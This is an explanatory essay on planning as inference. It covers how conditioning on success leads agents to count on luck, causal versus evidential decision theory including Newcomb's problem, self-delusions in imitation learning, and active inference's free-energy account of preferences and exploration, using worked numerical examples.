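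### Raising the bar for success

Russo traces the same failures to a mismatch between the definition of success and what the agent wants. Under Russo's proportional scoring, the lottery player scores receiving 10 as 1, receiving 5 as 0.5 and receiving nothing as 0. The sure option now succeeds 50% of the time and the lottery 10%. After conditioning on success, she takes the sure option five times in six and averages 4.33. Her successes still include lucky wins, but each outcome now counts in proportion to its value.

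Russo tests the more common shortcut, a success threshold, on 100 imaginary slot machines that each pay between 0 and 1. Ninety-nine are volatile, averaging 0.5 with most payouts close to 0 or 1. The other is reliable, averaging 0.9 with little variation. The recorded player chose machines at random, so the reliable one got 1% of the plays.

Russo's payout distributions let us work out how often each kind of machine clears a given threshold:

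| Threshold | Reliable machine | Typical volatile machine |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 92% | 30% |
| 0.90 | 58% | 20% |
| 0.98 | 5% | 9% |

With proportional scoring, the reliable machine's share of plays rises from 1% to 1.8%. With a threshold of 0.8, it rises to about 3%, because the two kinds of machine differ more in how often they pay above 0.8 than in their average payouts. With a threshold of 0.98, its share falls to about 0.6%, because it nearly always pays around 0.9 and exceeds 0.98 less often than the volatile machines do. An agent using this threshold does slightly worse than one that chooses at random.

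A formula in Russo's paper describes the trade-off. Write $I$ for the action-influence under proportional scoring and $\tilde{I}$ for the action-influence under the threshold. In any one situation,

$$\frac{\text{improvement with the threshold}}{\text{improvement with proportional scoring}} = \sqrt{\frac{\tilde{I}}{I}} \times \text{correlation}$$

The correlation is between how well each action scores under the threshold and how good it really is. Raising the threshold can increase the first factor for a while. Once the threshold favours volatile actions, the correlation shrinks and can become negative. If it is negative, a larger first factor does more damage.

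### Planning as inference

Decision Transformers learn from records, but an agent with a complete world model can also count on luck. *Planning as inference* means choosing actions by assuming a good outcome and working out what the agent must have done. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) traces the idea to work by Hagai Attias in 2003 and by Marc Toussaint and Amos Storkey in 2006. The approach is appealing because engineers can reuse the many existing methods for calculating probabilities.

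Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, explains the standard way to turn rewards into evidence. Add to each step an imaginary event $O$, meaning "this step was optimal", with probability

$$P(O \mid s, a) = e^{r(s,a)}$$

where $r$ is the reward. (A probability cannot exceed 1, so one first subtracts a constant to make every reward zero or negative. This doesn't affect which action comes out ahead.) Then condition on every step having been optimal. The probability of a whole course of events becomes proportional to its original probability times the exponential of its total reward.

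If actions have certain results, this works well: the course of events with the highest reward becomes the most probable. Chance causes trouble. The value of an action in ordinary planning is its reward plus the *average* value of the situations it may lead to. In exact inference it is

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{V(s')}\right]$$

where $V(s')$ is the value of the next situation and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over what might happen. Exponentials grow so fast that one excellent possibility can outweigh many bad ones. Levine calls the resulting values optimistic and warns that they lead to risk-seeking behaviour.

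For the lottery player, the sure option correctly has a value of 5. The lottery has a value of $\log(0.1 \times e^{10} + 0.9 \times e^{0})$, or 7.7, although it pays 1 on average. If she starts out equally likely to choose either, then after inference she enters the lottery 94% of the time and, when she enters, puts her chance of winning above 99.9%. She still counts on luck, even though this time she conditioned only on having done well and not on receiving 10.

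Levine fixes this by holding the probabilities of chance events at their true values and letting inference change only the policy. The logarithm and exponential then no longer apply to chance events, so the lottery's value drops to 1 and she enters it about 2% of the time. *MDP Planning as Policy Inference* (2026) instead treats the policy itself as the unknown and makes each policy more or less probable according to its *expected* return. A single lucky run then gets no special weight, because the calculation doesn't infer which run occurred.

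### Four kinds of inference

Researchers have used "planning as inference" to mean several different calculations. Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues (2024) compare them in *What type of inference is planning?* and conclude that, when chance is involved, planning is a type of inference different from all the usual ones.

A courier who cares only about arriving on time can take either of two routes. The direct route gets her there on time 60% of the time, whatever she does along the way. The other route has a sign that shows which of two bridges is open that day, and each bridge is equally likely to be the open one. If she reads the sign and takes the open bridge, she is always on time.

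| Type of inference | What it does with actions | What it does with chance events | Direct route | Bridge route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | averages over all of them | averages | 60% | 50% |
| MAP | picks the best, jointly with chance events | picks the single likeliest success | 60% | 50% |
| Marginal MAP | picks the best sequence in advance | averages | 60% | 50% |
| Planning | picks the best response to each situation | averages | 60% | 100% |

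Marginal inference undervalues the bridge route because it treats her choice of bridge as random. MAP (*maximum a posteriori*) inference looks for the most probable explanation, but it evaluates one complete story at a time, and "the left bridge is open and she takes it" has a probability of only 50%. Marginal MAP requires her to commit to a bridge before she sees the sign, and only planning inference lets her choose after seeing it.

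Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues express all four as one optimisation problem. Each looks for the set of beliefs about actions and events that scores highest on two things added together: how probable and rewarding the expected course of events is, and an *entropy*, a measure of how spread out the beliefs are. The four types differ only in which entropies they count. Marginal inference counts uncertainty about the action and about what follows it, which separates into two parts:

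$$H(s', a \mid s) = H(a \mid s) + H(s' \mid s, a)$$

Planning keeps the second part and leaves out the first. The calculation then favours uncertainty about what might happen but not about what to do, so the beliefs concentrate on the best action in each situation. Nuijten and colleagues explain that without the correction, the beliefs can be too optimistic, concentrating on favourable situations that the policy cannot bring about. With the correction, the policy attains the value that the calculation assigns to it. On three small grid worlds, their agents did worse without the correction.

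With an outcome that either happens or doesn't, such as arriving on time, leaving out the action entropy is enough, and planning inference gives the policy with the highest chance of success. For graded rewards there is one more setting to get right. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues multiply rewards by a number $\lambda$ before taking exponentials, and score a policy by

$$\frac{1}{\lambda} \log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\lambda R}\right]$$

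where $R$ is the total reward. At $\lambda = 1$ the lottery still scores 7.7 and planning inference still enters it. As $\lambda$ shrinks the score approaches the ordinary average, and below about 0.44 the sure 5 wins. Shrinking $\lambda$ would not rescue marginal inference, which becomes less optimistic but also less decisive, until it is choosing between the lottery and the sure option almost at random. Planning inference always picks the option with the highest score, however small the difference, so it can take $\lambda$ down to zero and become ordinary planning.

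The experiments mostly agree with the theory. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues varied how random the environment was across 5,000 small artificial problems. In the most random ones, an approximate version of planning inference chose better actions than exact versions of the other three types of inference. In the least random ones, exact MAP and marginal MAP did better, because they are nearly correct there and the approximation adds its own errors. In another test, the agent could give up some reward to change its surroundings so that it had to react to them less. The planning inference method left them alone and earned 1, while a method based on marginal MAP made the change and earned 0.33.

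They also used six sets of problems from a 2011 planning competition. On the four that involve almost no chance, planning inference was competitive with the best existing methods. On the other two, it was clearly ahead of the leading marginal MAP method. Even those two are much less random than the artificial problems on which planning inference did best, so the competition results provide little evidence about highly random tasks.

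### When the methods agree

In a deterministic environment, an agent has no luck to count on. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues prove that MAP, marginal MAP and planning inference all give the same answer there. Marginal inference gives different values but still leads to the right choices when the outcome is binary. ESPER also reduces to ordinary return conditioning in a deterministic environment.

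In such a world, an agent that conditions exactly on the outcome at every step reaches it every time, as long as its habits could lead there from where it starts, however rarely. This is because any sequence of actions that worked once will work again. This is why random walks were enough to teach a Decision Transformer the shortest path.

Slight randomness in the environment usually does little harm. Štrupl and colleagues prove that, under some further conditions, repeated conditioning gives nearly the best results in finite environments that are close enough to deterministic. Their guarantee does not cover environments with substantial randomness, and they give an example of one in which an arbitrarily small change in the probabilities makes the agent's success rate jump.

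Whether a language model faces chance depends on what counts as its environment. Russo treats text generation as deterministic because each word the model picks is added to the text. Paster and colleagues list conversation among the tasks that involve chance. A model writing a proof alone faces no chance events between words. But when a model talks with someone, its records of successful conversations will include some in which the other person happened to be easy to please.

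## Should an agent treat its own actions as evidence or as causes?

In most decisions, an agent should treat its actions as causes, because an action can accompany a good outcome without helping to cause it. Suppose a dispatcher reads the traffic report each morning before he sends out the vans. On clear days he sends them by motorway, and on congested days by other roads. Clear and congested days are equally common. Whichever route a van takes, it has a 90% chance of arriving by noon on a clear day and a 30% chance on a congested one.

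In the dispatcher's log, 90% of the motorway vans arrived by noon, compared with 30% of the road vans. The motorway looks three times as good only because the dispatcher never used it on congested days. A new courier who cannot see the traffic report will meet clear and congested days equally often on either route, so she will arrive by noon on 60% of days whichever route she takes.

If she conditions the log on arriving by noon, she takes the motorway 75% of the time (0.5 × 0.9 / 0.6), up from the dispatcher's 50%. She gains nothing from the increase.

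Ordinary planning can go wrong in the same way. Suppose again that arriving by noon is worth 10 and the motorway toll costs 5. If the courier takes her probabilities straight from the log, the motorway is worth 0.9 × 10 − 5 = 4 and the road is worth 0.3 × 10 = 3, so she pays the toll. In fact, the motorway is worth 1 to her and the road is worth 6.

### Observing an action and setting it

The courier can learn from the log how often vans arrive by noon when the dispatcher has sent them by motorway. What she needs to know is how often they would arrive if she sent them that way herself, without his reasons. An *intervention* sets an action from outside its usual causes, and the computer scientist Judea Pearl writes it as $do(a)$. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, give formulas for both probabilities. With $h$ for a hidden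 fact, here the traffic, they are:

$$P(G \mid a) = \sum_h P(G \mid h, a)\,P(h \mid a)$$

$$P(G \mid do(a)) = \sum_h P(G \mid h, a)\,P(h)$$

The two formulas differ only in the last term. Given that the dispatcher chose the motorway, the day was certainly clear, so the first formula gives 90%. If the courier chooses the motorway, the chance of a clear day is still 50%, so the second gives 60%. If she could read the report herself, the two formulas would agree, because she would learn nothing more about the traffic from her choice.

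Nobody can work out the second number from the log alone. The same log could come from another town where traffic never varies, the dispatcher chooses routes by tossing a coin, and the motorway really does get 90% of vans to their destination by noon, compared with 30% for the road. In that town, the courier should take the motorway. To tell the two towns apart, she needs to know how the dispatcher chose, or to try both routes at random for a while.

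### Newcomb's problem

Philosophers have built a general theory of choice on each of these probabilities. Richard Jeffrey developed *evidential decision theory*, in which an agent should maximise expected value using $P(o \mid a)$. The best action is the one the agent would be most pleased to learn it had taken. *Causal decision theory* uses $P(o \mid do(a))$ instead. Allan Gibbard, William Harper and David Lewis were among its early defenders.

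Robert Nozick published the standard test case, Newcomb's problem, in 1969. You can take an opaque box, or take both it and a transparent box that holds $1,000. A very reliable predictor has already forecast your choice. If the forecast was that you would take only the opaque box, the predictor put $1 million in it, and otherwise left it empty. (You never learn the forecast, so it can't influence you.)

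Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever choice people make. Taking one box is then worth $990,000 by the evidential calculation, and taking both is worth $11,000. The causal calculation uses the same chance $p$ that the box is full for both choices, so taking one box is worth $p$ × $1 million and taking both is worth $1,000 more.

The best argument for taking both boxes is that the money is already in place. If the opaque box is full, taking both gets you $1,001,000 instead of $1 million, and if it is empty, $1,000 instead of nothing. A friend who could see inside would tell you to take both in either case.

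The best argument for taking one box is that people who do so nearly always leave with a million, while people who take both nearly always leave with a thousand, and you know this before you choose. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* adds the more general point that evidential theorists can say rational people never choose an act when a more desirable one is available, while causal theorists have to deny this.

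Causal theorists reply that comparing the winnings of one-boxers and two-boxers is unfair, because the predictor offered them different amounts of money. The dispute is partly about whether to compare people, which favours one-boxing, or the options open to one person given what is in the box, which favours two-boxing. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains that writers on both sides often say one theory does better without defining what doing well means. Philosophers still disagree. In a 2009 survey that Everitt and colleagues cite, 31.4% of philosophers favoured taking both boxes and 21.3% favoured taking one.

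At these stakes, evidential theorists take one box even if the predictor is much less than 99% accurate, as long as it is right more than 50.05% of the time. Everitt and colleagues therefore think problems with this structure are fairly common, for example when employers try to predict whether an employee will be trustworthy.

They also describe a case that seems to favour causal theory. A parasite gives people unpleasant symptoms and makes them fond of cats. Someone hands you a kitten, and you would enjoy stroking it. People who stroke kittens are more likely to have the parasite, so under evidential theory you should not stroke the kitten, even though doing so cannot infect you.

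Evidential theorists can reply to the dispatcher case that an action is evidence about a hidden fact only if the agent is more likely to take it when the fact holds. The dispatcher was more likely to choose the motorway on clear days, but the new courier isn't, because she hasn't seen the report. If she knows this about herself, her own $P(G \mid a)$ is 60% for both routes, and the two theories agree. Her mistake was to use the dispatcher's choices as evidence about her own. This reply isn't available in Newcomb's problem, because the predictor is usually right however you decide.

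### Conditioning is evidential, but it does not maximise

Conditioning on an outcome resembles evidential decision theory because both use the observed correlation between actions and outcomes, whether or not the actions cause the outcomes. But an evidential agent considers the value of every possible outcome and always takes the best action, while an agent that conditions considers one outcome and adjusts how often it takes each of its usual actions.

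Suppose an agent in Newcomb's problem conditions on receiving at least $1 million. If she took one box half the time in the past, she will now do so 99% of the time, much like an evidential decision theorist. If she took one box only 1% of the time, conditioning raises that to 50%. An evidential decision theorist with the same history would take one box every time.

If she conditions on receiving $1,001,000, she always takes both boxes. The only way to get that sum is to take both when the predictor has made a mistake, which happens 1% of the time. She makes the same error as the lottery player, counting on an event she cannot control.

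### Models that treat their own guesses as evidence

The new courier's mistake matters for machines that learn to predict what people do and then act on those predictions. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates it with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens it. A model learns from records that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew.

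After observing the expert choose box 1, the model correctly predicts with certainty that the box holds the prize. But when it has to choose for itself, it gives each box a probability of 50% and picks box 1 at random. If it then treats its own pick as it treated the expert's, it again predicts the prize with certainty, although the real chance is 50%. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. They avoid it by treating the model's own actions as interventions, so that the model learns from the results of its actions but not from the fact that it took them.

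Their next example shows how the error can build up. An expert plays five slot machines, the best of which pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert chooses the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Ortega and colleagues had a model with exactly these probabilities imitate the expert for 20 plays without being told which machine was best.

When the model treated its past choices as evidence, it settled on the best machine in one run out of three. In another run it chose the same bad machine 19 times, although that machine paid out only five times. When it treated its choices as interventions, it chose the best machine on at least four of the last five plays in every run.

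The model kept returning to a bad machine because it counted its own choices as the expert's. The expert is six times as likely to choose a machine if it is the better of any two being compared, so the expert's choice multiplies that machine's odds of being better by six. A loss divides those odds by only three. The model therefore doubled a machine's odds every time it played that machine and lost.

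Conditioning on a goal can mislead an agent before it takes any step toward that goal. Ortega and colleagues point out that choosing a goal is itself an action, and that conditioning on it gives the agent false information about hidden facts. When the new courier conditions on arriving by noon, her implied probability of a clear day rises from 50% to 75%, although her goal has no effect on the traffic.

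Language models can make the same mistake, because they predict text by people who knew things the text does not reveal. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that has to name the author of a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". The guess then becomes part of the text from which the model predicts the next words. In human writing, a name in that position usually comes from someone who knew who wrote the paper, so the model may continue as if Maxwell wrote it. Ortega and colleagues expect little harm when the rest of the text already reveals most of what the writer knew.

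### Asking the expert, or exploring first

Ortega and colleagues' solution is to keep the expert present during training. The model predicts what the expert would do and acts on its own guess. The expert then shows what the right action would have been at that step, and the training program scores the model on the probability it had given to that action. Because the model's guesses do not depend on the hidden fact, it learns not to treat them as evidence about that fact.

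This works only if the expert knows the hidden fact and is available to answer. Recorded demonstrations are not enough in general. If the model opens box 2 where the expert opened box 1, the record doesn't show what would have happened next. The model can't switch to another record in which the expert opened box 2, because the prize may have been elsewhere that time. Ortega and colleagues leave learning from records alone as an open problem, and note that collecting more records would not solve it.

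*Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that does not need the expert's answers. Its example is a self-driving car that learned from drivers who slow down when the forecast warns of ice. The car has no forecast, and may conclude from its own high speed that there is no ice. In the proposed method, the learner first explores the real environment and learns to infer the hidden fact from how the environment responds. It then uses this skill both to infer what the experts knew in each demonstration and to guide its own actions. The method did better than plain imitation in the paper's tests.

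They also prove that demonstrations alone can be enough under strong assumptions. The hidden fact must stay the same throughout each demonstration, and there must be infinitely many demonstrations, each infinitely long and repeatedly covering every combination of situation and action.

A similar-looking error has a different cause. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes a car that can see its own dashboard and learns to brake whenever the brake light is on, because in the records the light usually came on just before more braking. The car may be able to see everything it needs and still rely on the wrong cue.

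### Which player is the model imitating?

A model may also be unsure whom it is imitating. Douglas and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win. Starting with a heart wins half the time, whatever follows, and every other sequence loses.

Suppose the model learns from players who choose at random. They win a quarter of the games they start with a diamond and half of those they start with a heart, so a model that conditions on winning starts with a diamond only a third of the time. After a diamond, it always plays two more, because that is the only way to win from there. Its first choice is therefore based partly on mistakes that random players make after a diamond and that it would never make. It wins two-thirds of its games, but it would win all of them if it always started with a diamond.

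Douglas and colleagues call this *predictor-policy incoherence*. It can persist even when some players are good. Suppose one player in ten is an expert who always plays three diamonds. A player who opens with a diamond is still a random player 82% of the time, and diamond openings win only 39% of the time, so opening with a heart still looks better.

They propose repeating the conditioning by training the model again on its own winning games. In the version with random players, the model's share of diamond openings rises from a third to a half after one more round, then to two-thirds, then to 80%. Like Brun and Sun, they prove that exact repetition leads to the best policy, in their case for finite tasks in which every action starts with a positive probability.

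Douglas and colleagues tested the idea on tic-tac-toe. Their model learned from a list of every possible game and then played against random opponents, conditioned on winning. A win scored 1 and a draw 0.5.

| | Average score going first | Average score going second |
|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| After one round | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| After two rounds | 0.83 | 0.68 |

The scores rose, but the measured incoherence did not fall steadily. When the model went first, incoherence dropped from 4.48 to 4.05 and then rose to 4.63. This doesn't contradict the proof, which establishes coherence only in the limit, but it leaves unclear how much of the improvement in scores came from the cause Douglas and colleagues propose.

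Retraining should also reduce self-delusions, but another of their experiments shows a limit to what that achieves. Experts opened a padlock with 15 switches. The correct settings for ten switches were the same in every game, and the other five changed. The experts knew all 15 settings, but the model could learn only the ten that stayed the same. After training on the experts' games, it wrongly expected its own flips of the other five switches to be correct.

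Retraining the model on its own attempts, with failures labelled as failures, cut the measure of this delusion from 1.39 to 0.18. The model became much better at predicting whether it had opened the lock, but the share of locks it opened barely changed, from 16.3% to 17.1%, because it still lacked the code.

Something similar would happen to the new courier. If she logs her own trips, the log will show the true figure of 60% for both routes and correct her false belief. But because neither route now does better than the other, conditioning on that log will leave her motorway share at 75%, even though favouring the motorway doesn't help her.

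Whether training a model on its own output helps depends on what the training data contain. Ortega and colleagues warn that if a model's text is added to a general collection and the model trains on it as if people had written it, the training will only confirm its errors. In the padlock experiment, the model learned from its own actions together with what actually happened.

### Agents that predict themselves

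Some researchers think that an agent should treat its actions as evidence after all, if it has an accurate account of where they come from. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, describe an ideal evidential decision-maker that predicts its own actions along with everything else. Each of its hypotheses covers a whole world, including the agent. When it considers an action, it gives more weight to the worlds in which it would take that action. It then chooses the action with the best expected results.

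They mainly have in mind agents that meet others like themselves. Suppose two copies of one program must each cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Whatever its copy does, an agent gains 1 by defecting, so a causal agent defects. Its copy does too, and each gets 1. An evidential agent that knows it is facing an exact copy expects the copy to make the same choice, so it cooperates and gets 2.

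Meulemans and colleagues argue that causal decision theory is right for an agent outside the system it is modelling, and that evidential decision theory is more natural when the agent's decision is an event in that system. A causal theorist can answer that being part of the world does not give an agent any influence over a copy of itself. This is the same disagreement as in Newcomb's problem.

Meulemans and colleagues' proposal is compatible with Ortega and colleagues' warning. The prize-seeking model went wrong because it wrongly treated its own choices as those of an expert who knew where the prize was. Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agent's predictions become accurate over time if its hypotheses include the true world, with the agent itself in it. Under that condition, the new courier would learn that her choice of route carries no information about the traffic.

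The ideal agent can still get stuck with false beliefs about its own actions. Suppose a courier is convinced that she takes the back lanes only on disastrous days. She would treat choosing them as evidence of a disastrous day, so she never takes them and never learns that she is wrong. Meulemans and colleagues prove that, for any fixed deterministic policy, some set of beliefs of this kind makes that policy look best. Trying actions at random can correct such beliefs, but it can also be dangerous.

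No computer could run the ideal agent exactly, and practical approximations will probably not include the true world among their hypotheses. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study what can happen in that case. Their agent also predicts its own actions and observations together, but its method of choosing actions is too complex to be among its hypotheses. They place it in a trivial world that returns each action as the reward. An adversary can choose a sequence of actions for which the agent never reliably learns this rule. A standard adjustment that makes the agent's probabilities add up to 1 fixes the problem in worlds without chance. Nobody knows whether the unadjusted agent would ever choose such a sequence itself.

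## Does active inference show that planning is a kind of prediction?

Active inference shows that planning and prediction can share mathematics, but an agent still has to distinguish what it wants from what it expects. The neuroscientist Karl Friston developed the theory to explain perception, learning and action together. In it, an agent encodes what it wants as what it expects to observe, then acts to make its observations match that expectation. Someone standing in the cold "expects" to be warm, and removes the mismatch by going indoors.

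*Schema-based active inference supports rapid generalization of experience* (2026) lists three ways to reduce such a mismatch. An organism can change its beliefs about the world (perception), adjust its model of how the world works (learning) or change the world (action). Only the third helps the person in the cold. If she only changed her belief, she would correctly conclude that she is cold and stay where she is.

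The theory therefore needs some expectations that the agent doesn't revise when evidence contradicts them. These are the *prior preferences*, a probability distribution over observations that assigns high probabilities to the ones the agent wants. They have the form of a description, like the detective's list in Anscombe's example, but the agent uses them as the shopper uses his list, to guide what it does.

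Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, explain that the agent then assumes it has reached its goal and infers what it most probably did. This is conditioning on an outcome, but with a distribution of wanted observations instead of a single observation.

### Free energy

According to the theory, perception works by reducing a quantity called *variational free energy*:

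$$F = \underbrace{D_{KL}\big[Q(s)\,\|\,P(s)\big]}_{\text{complexity}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{Q}\big[\ln P(o \mid s)\big]}_{\text{accuracy}}$$

Here $o$ is an observation, $s$ is the hidden state behind it, $P$ is the agent's model and $Q$ is its current belief about $s$. Complexity is the KL divergence between the agent's current belief and its starting belief. Accuracy is high when the current belief explains the observation well.

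Suppose the new courier, who can't see the traffic report, learns that a van arrived by noon. As before, clear and congested days are equally common, and vans arrive by noon on 90% of clear days and 30% of congested ones. If she leaves her belief in a clear day at 50%, the free energy is 0.65. If she raises it to 75%, the value given by Bayes' rule, complexity rises from 0 to 0.13 but the free energy falls to 0.51.

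No other belief gives a lower figure. The minimum equals the *surprise* of the observation, $-\ln P(o)$, where $P(o)$ is the 60% probability of an on-time arrival. So far she has only updated a forecast, without using her preferences.

Planning concerns observations that the agent hasn't made yet, so the theory adds a second quantity, *expected free energy*. Millidge and colleagues split it into a goal-seeking part and an information-seeking part. Writing $T(o)$ for the prior preferences, the expected free energy of an action is

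$$G(a) = \underbrace{-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ln T(o)\big]}_{\text{goal-seeking}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\Big[D_{KL}\big[Q(s \mid o, a)\,\|\,Q(s \mid a)\big]\Big]}_{\text{information gain}}$$

The agent favours actions with a low $G$. The first part of $G$ is low when the action is likely to produce observations the agent wants. The second part is how much the agent expects its beliefs to change. The formula subtracts this second part, so the agent also favours actions it expects to learn from.

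Suppose the courier gives arriving by noon a preference of 0.9 and arriving late a preference of 0.1. She knows from experience that her usual route gets her there by noon on 60% of mornings. She has never tried the back lanes, but she thinks they either always get her there by noon or never do, so one trip would tell her which. She considers the two possibilities equally likely.

| Route | Chance of arriving by noon | Goal-seeking part | Information gain | Expected free energy |
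|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual route | 60% | 0.98 | 0 | 0.98 |
| Back lanes | 50% | 1.20 | 0.69 | 0.51 |

She takes the back lanes, which conditioning on arriving by noon would never have led her to try.

The goal-seeking part is the formula for ordinary planning in another form, because minimising it is the same as maximising expected value if we set $U(o) = \ln T(o)$. The 0.9 in the example therefore expresses only how much worse the courier considers it to be late. It is not her forecast, which is a 50% or 60% chance of arriving on time.

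Whoever sets the courier's preference for arriving on time also sets how much she explores. Supporters of active inference consider it an advantage that exploration follows from the formula, while other methods add a separate bonus for it. But if her preference were above about 99.9%, the back lanes' lower chance of success would outweigh what she could learn, and she would keep to her usual route.

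### The dark room

One objection to active inference is that agents who act to avoid surprise should find a dark, quiet room and stay there. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand Friston On Free Energy* (Alexander, 2018) discusses Friston's answer. Friston accepts that people do this every night when they go to bed, but says they can't keep it up because they would eventually meet surprising states such as dehydration. Alexander replies that people would then want to lie in bed as much as possible and get up only grudgingly, which is very different from what we observe.

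The more common answer is that people have built-in expectations of light, company and activity, and that a dark room violates them. This solves the problem, but only by changing what "surprise" means. Someone in a dark room can forecast continued darkness almost perfectly, so her surprise measured against that forecast is close to zero. If her prior preferences give darkness a probability of 1%, her surprise measured against them is 4.6 nats. She leaves because she dislikes the dark, which is also why an ordinary planner would leave.

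King (2025), in *The Way You Go Depends A Good Deal On Where You Want To Get*, thinks this answer is technically true but misses the point. Entering a dark room would minimise *future* surprise, but King takes the theory to be about present surprise. The theory counts an agent's own actions among its observations, and these are the only observations the agent can change immediately. So the agent takes the action that is least surprising now, given its model and preferences.

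In King's example, there is a dark room on the left and a room with good but unknown food on the right. Suppose the agent prefers food to darkness, so its model gives going right a probability of 90%. Going right has a surprise of 0.11, and going left 2.30. The food might be any of 100 equally likely dishes, so seeing it will bring a further surprise of 4.6, but this doesn't affect the choice because it comes later.

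This account treats preferences as evidence. If the person in the cold assumes that she will soon be comfortable, the most probable thing for her to be doing now is walking indoors, so she walks indoors. King identifies this as planning as inference, and adds that the person's beliefs all turn out to be correct, since she was cold, went inside and got warm. King calls this a well-calibrated self-fulfilling prophecy.

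King explains well why a boring room doesn't have to attract this kind of agent. The claim about calibration is weaker, because it depends on the action reliably producing the outcome. For example, the lottery player's prediction that she will receive 10 is wrong nine times in ten.

Commenters on Alexander's post distinguished two procedures that people call "minimising prediction error". In the first, an agent adopts optimistic beliefs, infers what it would be doing if they were true, and does it. In the second, it plans ahead to make its future observations easier to predict. The second procedure could lead an agent to shut itself in a dark room, or to read a textbook so that less will surprise it later. The first gives it no reason to do either. King describes the first procedure, and evidence that people use it is not evidence that they use the second.

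### Where the interest in information comes from

An agent that minimises expected free energy also plans ahead, but it seeks information rather than avoiding it. The usual argument for expected free energy is that agents reduce free energy but can't know future observations, so they must reduce the free energy they expect. Millidge and colleagues checked whether this conclusion follows.

"Whence the Expected Free Energy?" presents a quantity as the natural extension of variational free energy to future observations. Like the original, it measures the divergence between the agent's beliefs and its model, and it is an upper bound on surprise. But it increases with information gain, so an agent that minimises it seeks reward while exploring as little as possible.

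They show that expected free energy is this quantity minus the expected information gain. Adding the gain back in the courier's example gives 1.20 for the back lanes and 0.98 for her usual route, so she keeps to it. The interest in information comes from the definition of expected free energy, and minimising free energy in the future does not require it.

This removes much of the supposed difference between active inference and methods that add a bonus for exploration, though it is not an argument against exploring. Millidge and colleagues propose a replacement, the divergence between the future an agent predicts and the future it desires, which still favors actions that gain information. Their agent has two models, an accurate one for forecasting and a deliberately biased one for its goals. They point out that it is hard to see how an agent with only a biased model could make accurate forecasts.

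### What inference needs before it becomes planning

Putting preferences into a model and then running ordinary inference does not yet produce a plan, as Nuijten and colleagues prove. They start from the free energy of a model that includes preferences and add two corrections at each step:

$$\underbrace{H(a \mid s)}_{\text{planning}} \;+\; \underbrace{2H(o \mid s', \theta) - H(s' \mid s, a) - H(o \mid s')}_{\text{information-seeking}}$$

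Here $s'$ is the next state, $o$ is what the agent observes there, and $\theta$ stands for fixed facts the agent doesn't know, such as the layout of a maze. The agent minimises the total. The first correction is the action entropy from Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues' account of planning, which stops the agent from counting on luck.

The second correction has three effects. One copy of $H(o \mid s', \theta)$ penalises *ambiguity*, meaning observations that are noisy even to an agent that knows the layout. The other copy, together with $-H(o \mid s')$, rewards *novelty*, meaning observations from which the agent will learn about the layout. The remaining term favours actions that could lead to many different states.

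Nuijten and colleagues tested versions of this objective on three games, with 1,000 attempts at each. In Frozen Lake, the agent has to avoid holes in the ice, and it can scan to make all its later readings nearly exact. In RockSample, it can leave immediately for a reward of 1, or first collect rocks that may be good or bad. Checking a rock gives one noisy reading. In Wumpus World, it looks for gold among pits and a monster, and a scan makes its readings more accurate for only one step.

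| Method | Frozen Lake: success | RockSample: average reward | Wumpus World: success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary inference with preferences | 51.9% | 1.00 | 1.2% |
| With the planning correction | 54.5% | 1.00 | 5.5% |
| Also favouring many possible next states | 50.0% | 1.00 | 24.0% |
| An earlier method that ignores novelty | 95.6% | 1.00 | 5.0% |
| With both corrections in full | 95.9% | 4.01 | 40.7% |

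The planning correction made little difference on its own. In Frozen Lake, a scan permanently improves the agent's readings, so penalising ambiguity is enough to make the agent scan. In RockSample, a check is useful only for what it reveals about one rock. Agents using any method that ignored novelty walked straight to the exit, while agents using the full method collected 98.7% of the good rocks.

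None of these versions kept the information-seeking terms but left out the planning correction, so the games don't show whether an agent needs both. A follow-up by Nuijten and de Vries (2026), *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors*, comes closer to testing this. They used a maze in which one of two places gives a reward of 1 and the other gives −1. The agent can also take a guaranteed 0.33. If it visits a cue, it learns which place gives the reward of 1 but is then moved to a random spot, so its next move has to depend on where it lands. They ran each method 100 times.

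| Method | Visited the cue | Reached the best outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary inference with preferences | 0% | 0% |
| With the planning correction | 0% | 44% |
| With information-seeking terms | 100% | 98% |
| The same, but planned actions can't depend on future states | 100% | 1% |

With ordinary inference, the agent took the safe 0.33 every time. The planning correction made it go for the larger prize, but without visiting the cue it could only guess where that prize was. The agent in the last row always collected the information but almost never used it well, because its plans could not make the choice between left and right depend on where it landed.

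The agent that reached the best outcome 98% of the time did not use the planning correction. In this maze, the information-seeking terms and the ability to react were enough. The argument for including both corrections therefore depends more on the mathematics than on these experiments.

### Two distributions with one name

Papers on active inference often write an agent's preferences as $P(o)$, the same symbol they use for the probability its model gives to an observation. Champion, Bowman and colleagues object in *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* that these are different distributions. They recommend giving the agent separate *forecast* and *target* distributions.

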